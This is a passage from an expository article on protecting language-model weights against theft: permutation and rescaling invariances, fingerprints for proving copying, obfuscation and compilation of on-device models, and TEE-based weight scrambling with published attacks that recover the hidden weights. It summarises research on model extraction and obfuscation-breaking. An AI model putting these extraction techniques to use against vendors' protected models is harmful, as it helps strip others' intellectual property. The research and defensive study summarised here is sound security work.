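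This makes weights more constrained than gates. A synthesis tool can replace an adder with one of quite different design, but the changes that preserve exactly what a fixed-size network computes mostly reorder and rescale the same parts. Even so, a feed-forward layer in Llama 2 7B has 11,008 units, and the number of ways to order them has almost 40,000 digits. As with the keys in logic locking, though, the number of possibilities is a poor guide to how much information they hide.

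### The same freedoms in a transformer

Transformers, the architecture behind nearly all large language models, have several kinds of freedom. The table combines examples from Zhao and colleagues and from *Interfaces and Modules* (2026), which studies networks that take other networks' weights as input.

| Part of the transformer | Permitted change | Why the outputs stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward units | Reorder them | The layer adds up their contributions |
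| Attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step) | Reorder complete heads | The layer adds up their contributions |
| Query and key matrices | Change one and make the opposite change to the other | Only their product affects the result |
| Value and output matrices | Change one and make the opposite change to the other | Only their product affects the result |

Query and key matrices show how this works. A head decides how much attention one token should pay to another by calculating a query from the first, a key from the second, and a score from the two. In the score, the query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K appear only as a product. The owner can therefore insert any matrix M that has an inverse, which cancels out:

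    (W_Q M)(M⁻¹ W_Kᵀ) = W_Q W_Kᵀ

This is like multiplying by 4 and then dividing by 4, except that M can mix a matrix's columns as well as rescale them. Many current models also rotate queries and keys according to each token's position in the text, which leaves fewer choices for M. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) points out that, because of freedoms like these, nobody can uniquely identify a model's individual projection matrices from what the model computes.

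How much two weight matrices can change without affecting the model's output depends on what lies between them. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) arranges the permitted changes in a hierarchy. Matrices that are multiplied directly can be changed using any invertible matrix M, but common activation functions such as GELU allow only a reordering of the hidden units.

The owner can also reorder the numbers in the lists that pass from layer to layer, as long as every matrix throughout the model is rearranged to match. *SELF* (2025) tested a reordering of this kind. The reordering changed the query and key weights substantially, but the model's output scores differed by only about 0.00008, which is small enough to come from rounding.

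None of these changes stops anyone from using the model, because the rewritten file runs on the same software and gives the same answers. Preventing use would require a change that the file does not itself undo, such as one that can be reversed only with a secret kept in protected hardware.

### Using a model without understanding it

Every netlist once had a readable source, but no readable version of a neural network's calculation has ever existed, even for the company that trained it. The company can still use, sell and improve the model, and so can anyone else who has the file. A thief would therefore lose very little if the weights were made even harder to read.

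Model weights differ most clearly from a netlist in how easily they can be changed. Even widening a counter in a netlist is hard without the RTL, but an engineer can adapt a language model by supplying examples of the desired behaviour and running training software that calculates how much to adjust each weight. The engineer doesn't need the original training data or code, or to know what any weight does.

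*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026, a different team from RTLREX's) compares models derived from Llama 2 7B. The smallest adaptation, for finance, used 5 million tokens of text, while the programming model Code Llama used 500 billion and the mathematics model Llemma about 700 billion. People have also merged several models by combining their weights, whereas a chip designer can't average two netlists and get a working circuit. One such merged model, EvoLLM-JP, comes from one Japanese model and two mathematical ones.

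Someone with only the weights can train the model further, but can't remove a dataset from the original training or repeat that training with a better architecture. For a company that wants a product, though, being able to adapt a finished model is often worth more than having the training recipe.

### Copies that only need to be close

Circuits usually have to be exactly right. In the mid-1990s, Intel spent $475 million replacing Pentium processors that, by one estimate, gave slightly wrong answers to one in nine billion random divisions. Some circuits, such as those that process images, tolerate small errors, but a company copying a processor would want a perfect copy.

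Buyers of models are much less strict, because the original is only approximately right. Many people run altered copies to save memory. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, often 4 instead of 16. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, but storing the weights this way would shrink Llama 2 7B from 13.5 GB to about 3.4 GB. Pruning removes whole parts of the network. Sheared LLaMA cut Llama 2 7B down to 1.3 billion weights, about a fifth of the original, and then trained what was left to recover much of the lost performance.

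These alterations change the outputs, so an owner can't use equivalence checking to show that a suspect model is a copy. They also mean that an attacker's failure to recover the exact weights doesn't prove that a scheme protected the model. The strength of the protection depends on how well the best available copy performs and how much it costs to make.

### How much people can read from the weights

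Understanding a network would still help someone who wanted to learn the owner's methods or find a hidden behaviour. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reported in March 2025 that people needed a few hours to understand the circuits its tools found for a single prompt of only tens of words. A circuit here is a group of connected parts of a network that together perform some task. The company also warned that some of what the tools showed might not reflect the underlying model.

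At the time, most researchers thought single neurons mixed unrelated concepts. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore trained a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the mixture into cleaner features, and studied those features instead of the neurons.

Several results from 2026 suggest that this detour may often be unnecessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that explaining a model's output takes no more neurons than it does learned features. In October, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers had misread the classic evidence for mixing. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of one early image model were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after changes to the architecture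 that kept the size and training data the same. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, presents this view as a working hypothesis.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), reports that people can describe neurons briefly and predict when they will be active. To test how few neurons a model needs, the researchers switched off, for each token, all but the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the parts of the network that the model had selected. This raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

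The pseudonymous writer inneratom-ai (2026) objects in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that this figure comes from one model, and repeats the test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. From the smallest to the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Explaining how a large model handles one token could therefore involve a great many neurons, even if each is easy to describe.

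Much of this work depends on running the model and watching which neurons become active, as analysts do when they simulate a netlist. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also compared the weights directly, matching each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base model. The differences helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately trained into the fine-tuned model. This is a risk for a company that sells a specialised version of a public model, because an analyst can subtract the public part and concentrate on the company's own work, as with open-source blocks on a chip.

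A full understanding of how models work is still far off. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering towards more immediate problems. Lindsey (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team there used to aim mainly at full understanding, but now favours research likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months.

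LOCA produces readable, provably equivalent versions of small netlists, but none of these teams has done so for a whole language model. In this sense weights are much harder to read than a netlist, though reordering and rescaling do not add to the difficulty. For example, a neuron that responds to legal language still responds to it after moving from position 12 to position 9,000.

### Fingerprints that survive rewriting

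An owner who can't prevent copying may still be able to prove it. *FNF* (2026) notes that reordering and scaling the weights can defeat a number-by-number comparison of the original and the suspected copy without affecting the model's outputs. Researchers have therefore looked for properties of a network, called fingerprints, that these changes don't alter.

One approach uses products of matrices, which stay fixed for the same reason that the products 2 and −3 did in the small network. *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) calculates two such products in each layer, one from the query and key matrices and one from the value and output matrices. It records their singular values, which describe how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. *SELF* also uses singular values, and its fingerprint barely changed in the reordering test and survived when the researchers mixed the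 query and key weights using random matrices.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the order of neurons to test whether two models were trained independently. Training starts from random weights, so a neuron's position in its layer has no meaning at first. If two models had separate random starts, neuron 500 in one should resemble neuron 500 in the other no more than it resembles any other neuron in that model's layer. Fine-tuning changes neurons but doesn't move them. The test pairs each neuron with its closest match in the other model and checks whether paired neurons tend to have the same position.

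The result is an exact p-value, the probability of a match this strong if the models were independent. Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 models that share the Llama 2 architecture and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama 2 70B.

This test depends on the positions of the neurons, so someone can defeat it by shuffling them after fine-tuning. A second test therefore lines up the neurons of the two models before comparing the models. It doesn't give exact p-values, but its scores for 141 independent pairs of models were spread out almost as true p-values would be. Scores for related pairs were close to zero, and stayed there even after the researchers retrained entire layers from scratch. The test also works when the architectures differ, and it identified the layers of Llama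 3.1 8B that Meta had used to build the smaller Llama 3.2 models.

Tang and colleagues compared six fingerprinting methods on 56 models from seven families. Each method scored pairs of models for similarity, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a match. One method, *AttnDiff* (2026), measures how a model's attention shifts between two prompts with conflicting meanings.

| Fingerprint | What it compares | Related pairs matched | Unrelated pairs rejected |
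|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | Weights, position by position | 91.7% | 100% |
| ICS | Combinations of weights that reordering leaves unchanged | 93.9% | 100% |
| REEF | Internal activity on the same inputs | 100% | 0% |
| CREF | Responses to particular concepts | 100% | 2.1% |
| AttnDiff | Shifts in attention | 100% | 28.6% |
| TrFP | Size of the changes made by each layer | 100% | 100% |

The two fingerprints based on weights, PCS and ICS, never flagged an unrelated model but missed some heavily modified derivatives. ICS gave Code Llama a similarity to Llama 2 of only 0.02. PCS also failed on reordered copies, scoring one of Llama 3.1 8B at 0.04, whereas ICS gave reordered copies a perfect 1.

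The fingerprints based on internal activity had the opposite problem, because they rated unrelated models as similar. REEF's usual measure of similarity is unreliable when it compares long lists of numbers from few test inputs. Two sets of 200 random lists, each 8,192 numbers long, scored 0.976. A corrected version reduced this to 0.001, but seven unrelated language models still averaged 0.69. The same architectures with random weights averaged 0.46, so training seems to make models more alike. A threshold higher than 0.5 would probably have helped AttnDiff, whose scores averaged 0.988 for related pairs and 0.751 for unrelated ones. It would not have separated REEF's related and unrelated pairs, because their scores overlapped.

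TrFP is Tang and colleagues' own method. It measures how much each layer changes the list of numbers h that passes through it, compared with the length of the list:

    ρ = ‖h_after − h_before‖ / ‖h_before‖

Length here means the square root of the sum of squares, which doesn't depend on the order of the numbers. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5. TrFP combines ρ with its change from layer to layer and the total distance from the start. Models fine-tuned from Llama 2 scored above 0.99, and most models pruned from it scored about 0.9.

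The team also tested an adversary who knows how TrFP works and trains a stolen model to lower its similarity score. The score fell almost to −1 on the adversary's own test inputs but stayed above 0.5 on the owner's private inputs, and stronger attempts damaged the model. The owner must therefore keep the test inputs secret. A perfect score on seven families is also limited evidence, because the team was testing its own method and a court would want to know how often the method would lead to false accusations of copying across thousands of models.

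Other fingerprints also have limits. Chen and colleagues tested a method that tracks how the overall size of the weights varies from layer to layer on more than 110 pairs of models. It can distinguish models of different sizes in one company's series from models with unrelated origins. This helps trace a model's history but doesn't show that anyone copied weights. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the singular values of the gate matrices, which stayed stable under instruction tuning, quantization and pruning. But *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that methods designed for text models were much worse at identifying models that also handle images.

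An owner can also add a mark to a model by changing its weights in ways that don't affect the outputs. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes watermarks that store an identifier in the weights this way. Anyone else who has the file can rewrite the weights too, so such a mark is probably more useful against careless copying than against deliberate disguise.

Even a conclusive fingerprint shows only that two models share an origin. It doesn't show which came first, whether both derive from a third model, or whether a licence allowed the copying. The best methods also need access to the suspect model's weights or internal activity. An owner can get this if the copier publishes the model or a court orders an inspection, but not from an online service alone. The owner can still compare the models' answers, but *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that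 fingerprints based on answers perform significantly worse. Some copying also leaves no trace in the weights for these tests to find. Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if they started from separate random weights, even if one learned everything from the other's answers.

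## Disguising and compiling model files on users' devices

Fingerprints can help an owner prove that someone copied a model, but most owners would rather keep people from getting the weights. This is hardest when the model runs on the customer's device, because the device holds everything needed to run it, including any decryption key.

### Models inside phone apps

An app that runs its model on the phone can keep the user's photos and messages there, answer without waiting for a server, and work without a connection. Huang, Zheng and colleagues give these reasons for running models on phones in their July 2026 survey, *Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems*. Their examples include an app that checks skin photos for signs of melanoma and Gemma 4, a family of Google language models with two versions small enough for phones.

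Anyone who installs an app that runs a model on the device also receives the model file. The file often has a standard extension, such as `.tflite` for Google's widely used TensorFlow Lite format, so software can automatically search thousands of apps for models. Someone who finds a model can reuse it, or study its weights to find inputs that make it produce wrong outputs.

*THEMIS* (2025), a paper on watermarking on-device models, found 1,345 unencrypted TFLite models and 21 encrypted ones in 403 Google Play apps, so about 1.5% were encrypted. The researchers still extracted roughly nine in ten of the encrypted models. An app has to decrypt its model before running it, and IEEE 1735 has the same weakness when it leaves a key on the buyer's computer.

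The true share of protected models is probably higher than 1.5%, because a search for TFLite files can miss disguised or compiled models. The count also has no category for obfuscated models. In an earlier study (2021), Sun and colleagues found that 41% of apps with machine-learning models did not protect them. The researchers extracted models from 66% of the apps that did. They counted apps instead of models and looked beyond TFLite, so comparing the two studies can't show whether protection has become more or less common.

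### Disguises for the file

*ModelObfuscator* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2023; a different team from the one behind HWRE-Bench) describes an early tool for disguising TFLite models. The tool combines five disguises and rewrites both the model file and the software library that runs it, which the developer ships together.

| Disguise | What it conceals | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Give every layer a random name | Which operation the layer performs | A larger library, since each renamed layer needs its own code |
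| Move the weights into the library's code | The weights and the dimensions of their tables | The library has to hold the weights |
| Declare false output sizes | How large each layer is | Negligible |
| Add false connections | Which layers feed which | Negligible |
| Add false layers | How many layers there are, and in what order | More memory |

The ten test models had 510 layers in total, which shared 50 type names. Renaming gave each layer its own name, so a convolution layer might be called "Tozwyu". The rewritten library interpreted each name correctly and ignored the false sizes, connections and layers, so the outputs were exactly the same as before.

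False connections and layers disguise large networks less well than small ones. Adding thirty of each reduced one measure of structural similarity from 1 to 0.48 for a fruit-recognition model, but only to 0.92 for a much larger model that estimates distances in photographs.

With twenty of each, the models used about 20% more memory and took about 1% longer to run. With thirty of each, the model files shrank to a few kilobytes, but the library grew by more than they shrank, adding between 3 and 60 MB to the app. In a later comparison, *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger increase in running time, 61% on six image models.

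Zhou and colleagues tried five existing tools for extracting or identifying models on ten models and their disguised versions. Each tool succeeded on at least eight of the originals and none of the disguised versions. One tool looks for a public model that resembles the one in the app, since many developers start from a public base model. Hiding the weights alone reduced its successes from eight to two, and only the combination of disguises reduced them to zero.

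These results are weak evidence of how well the disguise would work against an attacker who adapts to it. Four of the five tools expect a standard TFLite file, so they would fail on almost any nonstandard one. The library also has to use the real weights whenever the model runs, even if their names in the file are disguised. Song and colleagues extracted 97.76% of a disguised model's weights by watching it run.

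DynaMO, a 2024 successor from a team with the same lead author, multiplies the weights in one layer by a number and cancels the change in a later layer, much like the rescaling of units in the last section. Song and colleagues could extract only 51.6% of its weights. But the altered layers still compute the right answer when someone copies them together, so this figure doesn't mean that half the model was safe.

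### Keys delivered with the model

None of these disguises stops anyone from running a copied model. Song and colleagues therefore add a key to the DynaMO approach. If a layer's weights have been multiplied by α, a later layer has to multiply by 1/α, and their scheme, KeyObf, splits this correction into two factors:

    1/α = r_file × r_key

If α is 0.2, for example, the correction is 5. The file might hold 0.25 and the customer's encrypted credential might hold 20. Someone who copies the file without the credential gets wrong answers, even after removing the code that checks for it.

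The scheme's strength depends on how many such factors it uses, because an attacker only needs to guess them approximately. In one version of a small image model, accuracy stayed above 90% of its normal level when every factor was up to 3.2% too high or 4.8% too low. An automated search restored the model in all three attempts with ten factors, using at most 2,000 guesses each, but failed in all three with 88 or more. The search relied on the attacker knowing the range of possible factors and having 100 labelled images, but a more determined attacker could make more guesses.

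A paying customer doesn't need to guess the factors, because the customer's device decrypts them every time the model runs. Every customer receives the same factors, encrypted differently, so a single customer who leaked them could unlock the model for everyone. Song and colleagues assume that customers will not deliberately share their keys. Their protected models took 88% longer to run than the originals, and nearly all of the slowdown came from the disguises rather than the key.

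Huang and colleagues describe an older scheme, MMGuard, that derives the key partly from the app's digital signature, so a model copied into another app stops working properly. It worked automatically on 37 of 43 apps and made startup 50 to 69% slower. As they point out, the code that derives and checks the key is also on the user's device, where an attacker can study and change it.

### Compiled models

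A developer can also get rid of the model file by compiling the network. Compilers such as TVM and Glow turn it into an executable program, in which each operation becomes machine code. This looks closer to logic synthesis, since it removes the layer names and the standard format.

However, compiled networks are much more regular than most software. Take a tiny convolution that slides a 2 × 2 filter over a 3 × 3 image. If the pixels are p0 to p8, row by row, and the filter's weights are w0 to w3, the first two outputs are:

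    out0 = p0·w0 + p1·w1 + p3·w2 + p4·w3
    out1 = p1·w0 + p2·w1 + p4·w2 + p5·w3

A compiled image model can repeat the same calculation for each output, shifted one pixel to the right, so an analyst who works out how the program calculates one output can usually infer the rest. *Hardening Deep Neural Network Binaries against Reverse Engineering Attacks* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists other regularities that help the analyst. Compilers usually put each major operation in a separate function, and the program follows the same path for every input, so a single run on random numbers executes all of the code. Most ordinary programs take different paths for different inputs, which makes them harder to explore.

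Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroDeX*, used these regularities to turn compiled models back into ordinary ones. Their tool monitors the program as it runs and uses a language model, GPT-4o, to work out what some of the code does. They tested it on 96 programs compiled from 12 networks, mostly for recognising images. The weights had their full precision in 88 of the programs. The tool identified over 97% of the operations for both compilers, and after the team corrected a few mistakes, the recovered models were nearly identical to the originals.

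The other eight programs used quantized weights, and their recovered models matched the originals' top prediction only 72% of the time on average. Quantization uses scaling factors, which the compiler can merge with other multiplications, so a layer's recovered weights may be multiplied by an unknown number. The tool has to estimate these numbers from the program's outputs, which is far easier than learning all the weights from scratch.

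Identifying the operations and their settings in four of the networks took between 41 seconds and about five minutes, compared with up to 72 minutes for an earlier tool, BTD. BTD's published accuracy was also too optimistic, because more than half of its training examples for TVM reappeared in its test set. When Li and colleagues removed the overlap, BTD identified 55 to 80% of the operations on average, depending on the compiler version and settings. It could still recover the models once someone had corrected the errors, so the newer tool's main benefit is needing less time and expertise.

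### Obfuscators for compiled models

Software companies have long used obfuscators to make compiled programs harder to analyse. Zhong and colleagues applied four general-purpose obfuscators to six compiled models, then attacked the obfuscated models with an extended version of BTD. The attack recovered 98.5% of the functions, where recovering a function meant identifying its operation and settings, such as input dimensions. They then built their own obfuscator for neural networks, NeuroShield.

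| Obfuscator | Functions recovered, image models | Functions recovered, language-type models | Running time, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82 of 82 | 464 of 464 | 1 |
| Fusor | 82 of 82 | 464 of 464 | Up to 1.13 times |
| OLLVM | 82 of 82 | 464 of 464 | 1.8 to 7.1 times |
| Tigress | 82 of 82 | 440 of 464 | 194 to 633 times |
| Loki | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | Over 1,700 times |
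| NeuroShield | 1 of 33 | 201 of 426 | 1.08 to 1.36 times |

The general-purpose obfuscators mostly scramble control flow and whole-number arithmetic, but a neural network has little control flow, and its important arithmetic uses fractions. The attack recorded what the program calculated and discarded the instructions that didn't affect the result. It missed 24 functions, all protected by Tigress, because the recordings exceeded a one-terabyte limit. Loki made four of the models run so slowly or use so much memory that they never finished, so its row covers only two.

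The obfuscators did slow the attacker down. Analysing the image models took 38 minutes without protection and almost a week with Tigress, but the protected models would have run hundreds of times slower for users. The obfuscators can also stop an attacker who only reads the code without running it. DnD, a different attack tool that works this way, recovered nothing from image models protected by OLLVM, Tigress or Loki.

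NeuroShield targets the regularities. It merges several operations into one function, so the table shows fewer functions for it. It also adds false operations that run only when a chosen value inside the network falls outside the range seen during training. Random inputs often trigger these operations, which mislead the attacker. NeuroShield also rearranges loops so that no output is complete until late in the calculation. Rearranging the loops stopped none of the recoveries by itself, but it roughly tripled the time they took.

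The protection is much weaker for language-type models because their operations are connected in more complicated ways and are harder to merge. It also doesn't strictly preserve the model's function, since an unusual but genuine input can trigger a false operation too. This happened with 4% of the test inputs to a protein model, whose accuracy fell from 89.3% to 86.0%. The other models' accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. Zhong and colleagues recommend widening the permitted ranges by about half to avoid such errors.

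Zhong and colleagues also tested the false paths against software that tries to work out which inputs lead down which path. In five days it fully resolved only one of 34 functions. An attacker with realistic inputs would have less need for this analysis, but they expect attackers to lack such inputs, because other software may process the data before the program receives it. That seems optimistic for a phone app, which prepares its own inputs whenever the user takes a picture.

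### Hiding the arithmetic itself

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Floating-Point Computation for Deep Neural Network Binaries with Mixed Boolean-Arithmetic Obfuscation*, take a more expensive approach. For whole numbers, a program can replace an addition with an equivalent mixture of arithmetic and logic:

    x + y = (x XOR y) + 2·(x AND y)

For 5 and 3, which are 101 and 011 in binary, XOR gives 6 and AND gives 1, so the result is 6 + 2 × 1 = 8. Much longer mixtures of these operations can be difficult to simplify. The trick doesn't work directly on fractions, because computers store a fraction's sign, scale and digits in separate groups of bits. Hu and colleagues therefore convert each fraction into a whole number 2,240 bits long, do the disguised calculation exactly, and convert the result back. In their tests, the disguise never changed the outputs.

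BTD recovered only 4.51% of the functions. But the protected models ran about 40 times slower on average when a tenth of the fractional operations were disguised, and 62 times slower when all of them were. Tools designed to simplify such expressions also did better than BTD. Hu and colleagues gave three of these tools single expressions with the mildest disguise, and the tools recovered between 36 and 65% of them.

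### Weights built into a chip

A manufacturer could avoid shipping a model file or program by fixing the weights in a chip's wiring. The model would lose the portability that ordinary weights and netlists have, and every new version would need a new chip. An attacker would have to extract the netlist from microscope images. For a model with eight billion 4-bit weights, those images would have to capture 32 billion bits.

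However, a recovered netlist would contain the weights, because they would be part of the circuit. A few mistakes in the images might not matter, since a copied network only needs to be close to the original. The protection would come mainly from the cost of the laboratory work, so it would deter app copiers much more than it would deter a state or a large chip company.

### Which attackers lose time

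Even simple disguises can stop someone who scans app stores for standard model files. They probably prevent a lot of casual copying, and they take the developer little effort. The protection lasts until someone adapts the scanning tools, which only has to happen once for each popular disguise.

A competitor with skilled analysts is in a stronger position, because the analysts can install the app on their own phones and watch it run. Huang and colleagues consider this a practical attack, unlike one that requires control of somebody else's phone. Ordinary compilation may delay such a competitor by minutes or hours. The delay from NeuroShield or disguised arithmetic is harder to judge, because the tests mostly used tools that predate those disguises. ModelObfuscator also resisted every tool in its first evaluation in 2023, but DynaMO's developers reported the following year that watching the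 model run defeated it.

Language models are likely to shorten these delays. *Rethinking Neural Decompilation* (2026) tested one on 1,000 obfuscated samples of ordinary compiled code. When software ran several candidate answers and chose the best, the selected code passed its tests 79.5% of the time. Further training aimed at obfuscated code raised this to 88.8%. The samples weren't neural networks, and passing tests doesn't prove that two programs are equivalent, but the improvement suggests that attackers could use a published disguise to train their models.

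Disguising a model does not slow down someone who copies the whole program, unless the program needs a key. They can use the model but would have trouble adapting it, because TFLite files and compiled models normally lack what is needed for further training. A compiled model is therefore more like a netlist than ordinary weights are, because it is easy to copy but hard to change. Decompilation removes this obstacle, since the tool built by Li and colleagues produces a model in PyTorch, a standard program for training networks.

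## Scrambled weights with a secret kept in protected hardware

Disguised and compiled models run in ordinary memory, where the device's owner can watch the disguise being undone. Many processors also contain a trusted execution environment (TEE), such as Intel's SGX or Arm's TrustZone, which the owner isn't supposed to be able to read. This gives a vendor a place to keep a secret on a customer's machine, which IEEE 1735 did not provide.

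If the whole model ran inside the TEE, the customer would have only black-box access, as with an online service. But the TEEs in most devices can't use the graphics processor (GPU), and they have very little memory. *NNSplitter* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2023) puts the memory limit for applications in TrustZone at about 10 MB, while Llama 2 7B takes 13.5 GB. *TransLinkGuard* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) cites a roughly 50-fold slowdown for running a whole language model in a TEE, and *LoRO* (Xiong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a 112-fold slowdown.

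Many designs therefore split the work. The GPU, which the customer can watch, does the heavy calculations with scrambled weights. The TEE holds the secret needed to correct the results and does the lighter calculations.

### How the two processors share a calculation

*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) estimates that multiplying by weight matrices accounts for about 66% of a transformer's arithmetic, other multiplications inside attention for about 25%, and everything else for less than 8%. A TEE can manage the last part, but the vendor needs a way to run the multiplications outside it without revealing the weights.

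Suppose a layer has this small matrix:

    W = | 3  1  2 |
        | 4  2  1 |

For the input (2, 1), the first output is 2·3 + 1·4 = 10, and the full output is (10, 4, 5). To hide W, the TEE multiplies the three columns by 3, 5 and 2, and then moves the first column to the end:

    released = |  5  4   9 |
               | 10  2  12 |

The GPU multiplies the same input by this matrix and returns (20, 10, 30). The TEE moves the last number back to the front, which gives (30, 20, 10), and divides by 3, 5 and 2 to get (10, 4, 5).

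The correction takes little compute because it works on the outputs instead of the weights. Here the TEE does three divisions, while the GPU does six multiplications. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the GPU does about 16.8 million multiplications per token and the TEE only 4,096 divisions. Someone who copies the released matrix without the secret gets wrong outputs, and the errors build up from layer to layer.

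Scrambling the weights isn't enough by itself, because each layer's multiplication is a linear function, and its inputs and corrected outputs would give it away. Many designs therefore hide the inputs too. The TEE adds a list of secret random numbers, m, to the input x, and later subtracts the effect:

    (x + m)W − mW = xW

However, calculating mW for new random numbers takes as many multiplications as calculating xW, so the TEE would save nothing by using the GPU. Practical systems avoid this by calculating mW in advance for a few secret lists of numbers, then combining the lists in random proportions for each request. The noise looks new each time, but it is always a combination of the same few lists.

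Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, showed that this shortcut is a serious flaw. It amounts to reusing a secret key, so someone who observes enough requests can separate the noise from the data. In a system of the TransLinkGuard type, they recovered the secrets of one layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 in about six minutes, and the attack also worked at the scale of 405-billion-parameter models. The attack didn't require a flaw in the TEE or a public model for comparison. Fresh noise would prevent it, but Saini and colleagues consider this defense too slow and memory-intensive for large language models.

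### Four ways to scramble a matrix

*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, Tsinghua University, September 2026) shows that many published schemes combine the same four building blocks, even though the schemes look quite different from each other.

| Building block | What it does to the weights | How the TEE corrects the output |
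|---|---|---|
| Sparse change, S | Adds numbers to a few entries | Subtracts the effect of those entries |
| Low-rank change, L | Adds a full grid of numbers built from a few lists | Works out the effect from the lists and subtracts it |
| Column scaling, D | Multiplies each column by its own number | Divides each output by that number |
| Column shuffling, Π | Changes the order of the columns | Restores the order of the outputs |

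The low-rank change is the least obvious. Take the list (1, 2) and use 1, −1 and 2 times that list as the three columns:

    L = | 1  −1  2 |
        | 2  −2  4 |

Adding L to W changes all six weights. But the TEE can compute L's effect on the input (2, 1) by multiplying the input by its one list, (1, 2), which gives 2·1 + 1·2 = 4, and then multiplying 4 by 1, −1 and 2. For the larger matrix, this takes 8,192 multiplications instead of 16.8 million. The rank of L is the number of independent lists it needs, which is 1 here.

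Using all four blocks gives the combined form:

    released matrix = (W + S + L) D Π

Zhou and colleagues prove that any efficient sequence of these steps, in any order and with any repetitions, is equivalent to some version of this form. Two shuffles combine into one shuffle, and two scalings into one scaling. Scaling or shuffling leaves a sparse change sparse and a low-rank change low-rank. A designer therefore can't get a new kind of protection by adding more of the same steps.

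NNSplitter, one of the five best-known schemes, changes a few carefully chosen weights and stores their positions in the trusted execution environment (TEE). It picks weights with nearly equal values, so the TEE needs to store only one value for all of them. Changing 275 of the more than 11 million weights in an image model reduced its accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing among its ten categories. However, more than 99.99% of the weights remain unchanged and visible.

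TransLinkGuard shuffles the rows and columns of every layer in a different secret order, and the TEE rearranges the numbers as they pass from one layer to the next. The mathematics is the same as for shuffling columns alone. For quantized models, TSQP (2025) trains a set of weights to look unlike the originals and uses a secret scaling factor.

LoRO adds a low-rank change to the weights and reuses a few lists in all layers, which reduces the protected memory it needs from gigabytes to tens of megabytes. Xiong and colleagues report that their protected models took 1.49 times as long to run as unprotected ones. ArrowCloak, which Wang and colleagues propose in *Game of Arrows*, combines a low-rank change with scaling and shuffling.

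| Scheme | Released matrix | Does the secret change between uses? |
|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | W + S | No |
| TransLinkGuard | WΠ | No |
| TSQP | WD | No |
| LoRO | W + L | Yes |
| ArrowCloak | (W + L)DΠ | Yes |

The table covers only what each scheme does to the weight matrices. The complete systems have other parts, such as the noise that hides the inputs.

### Why scrambled columns are still recognisable

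You can think of a column of weights as an arrow. The column (3, 4) in the example became (9, 12), which is three times as long but points in the same direction, because its numbers are still in the ratio 3 to 4. Shuffling moves the column to another place in the matrix without changing its direction.

This matters because companies often fine-tune a public base model, and fine-tuning usually turns the arrows only slightly. The public model therefore shows roughly where each secret arrow should point, so the order and lengths are no longer well hidden.

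Wang and colleagues tested five earlier schemes and found that none hid the directions. The surrogate model, an imitation built by the attacker, was on average 1.67 times as accurate as one built with black-box access, compared with 1.70 times when there was no protection.

They designed ArrowCloak to fix this. It adds a different multiple of one secret arrow to each column, so every column changes direction. Their own attack did little better against ArrowCloak than against a model kept entirely in the TEE, and ArrowCloak had 2.83 times less overhead than keeping the whole model there. They also argued that recovering the weights would be as hard as "learning with errors", the problem of finding secret numbers from slightly inaccurate equations. Cryptographers believe this problem is hard and have built many encryption schemes on it.

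Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, found in August that this argument goes in the wrong direction. Proving that a new scheme is as hard to break as a known problem is to solve requires showing that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve the problem. Wang and colleagues instead rewrote ArrowCloak's equations to resemble the known problem. An easy problem can resemble a hard one, so the resemblance doesn't show that ArrowCloak is hard to break. Liu and colleagues also found that the rewritten equations hold only approximately after rounding, and that their numbers lack the randomness the hard problem requires.

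A faulty proof doesn't by itself make a scheme insecure, but ArrowCloak also has a structural weakness. All its additions lie along the same secret direction, which leaves a pattern across the matrix even though each column looks random. Using only the scrambled weights and the public base model, Liu and colleagues matched 99.92% to 100% of the columns in six combinations of model and task. The classification models they rebuilt agreed with the originals on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs.

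They also tried using more secret arrows on BERT-base, a small language model. With 64 arrows, the rebuilt model still agreed with the original on 95.53% of inputs. With 512, agreement fell to 48.05%, about what guessing would give on a task with two possible answers. So enough arrows stop this attack. But BERT-base is only 768 numbers wide, and correcting for 512 arrows in one of its square matrices would take about 786,000 multiplications per token, more than the roughly 590,000 the TEE would need to do the whole matrix multiplication itself.

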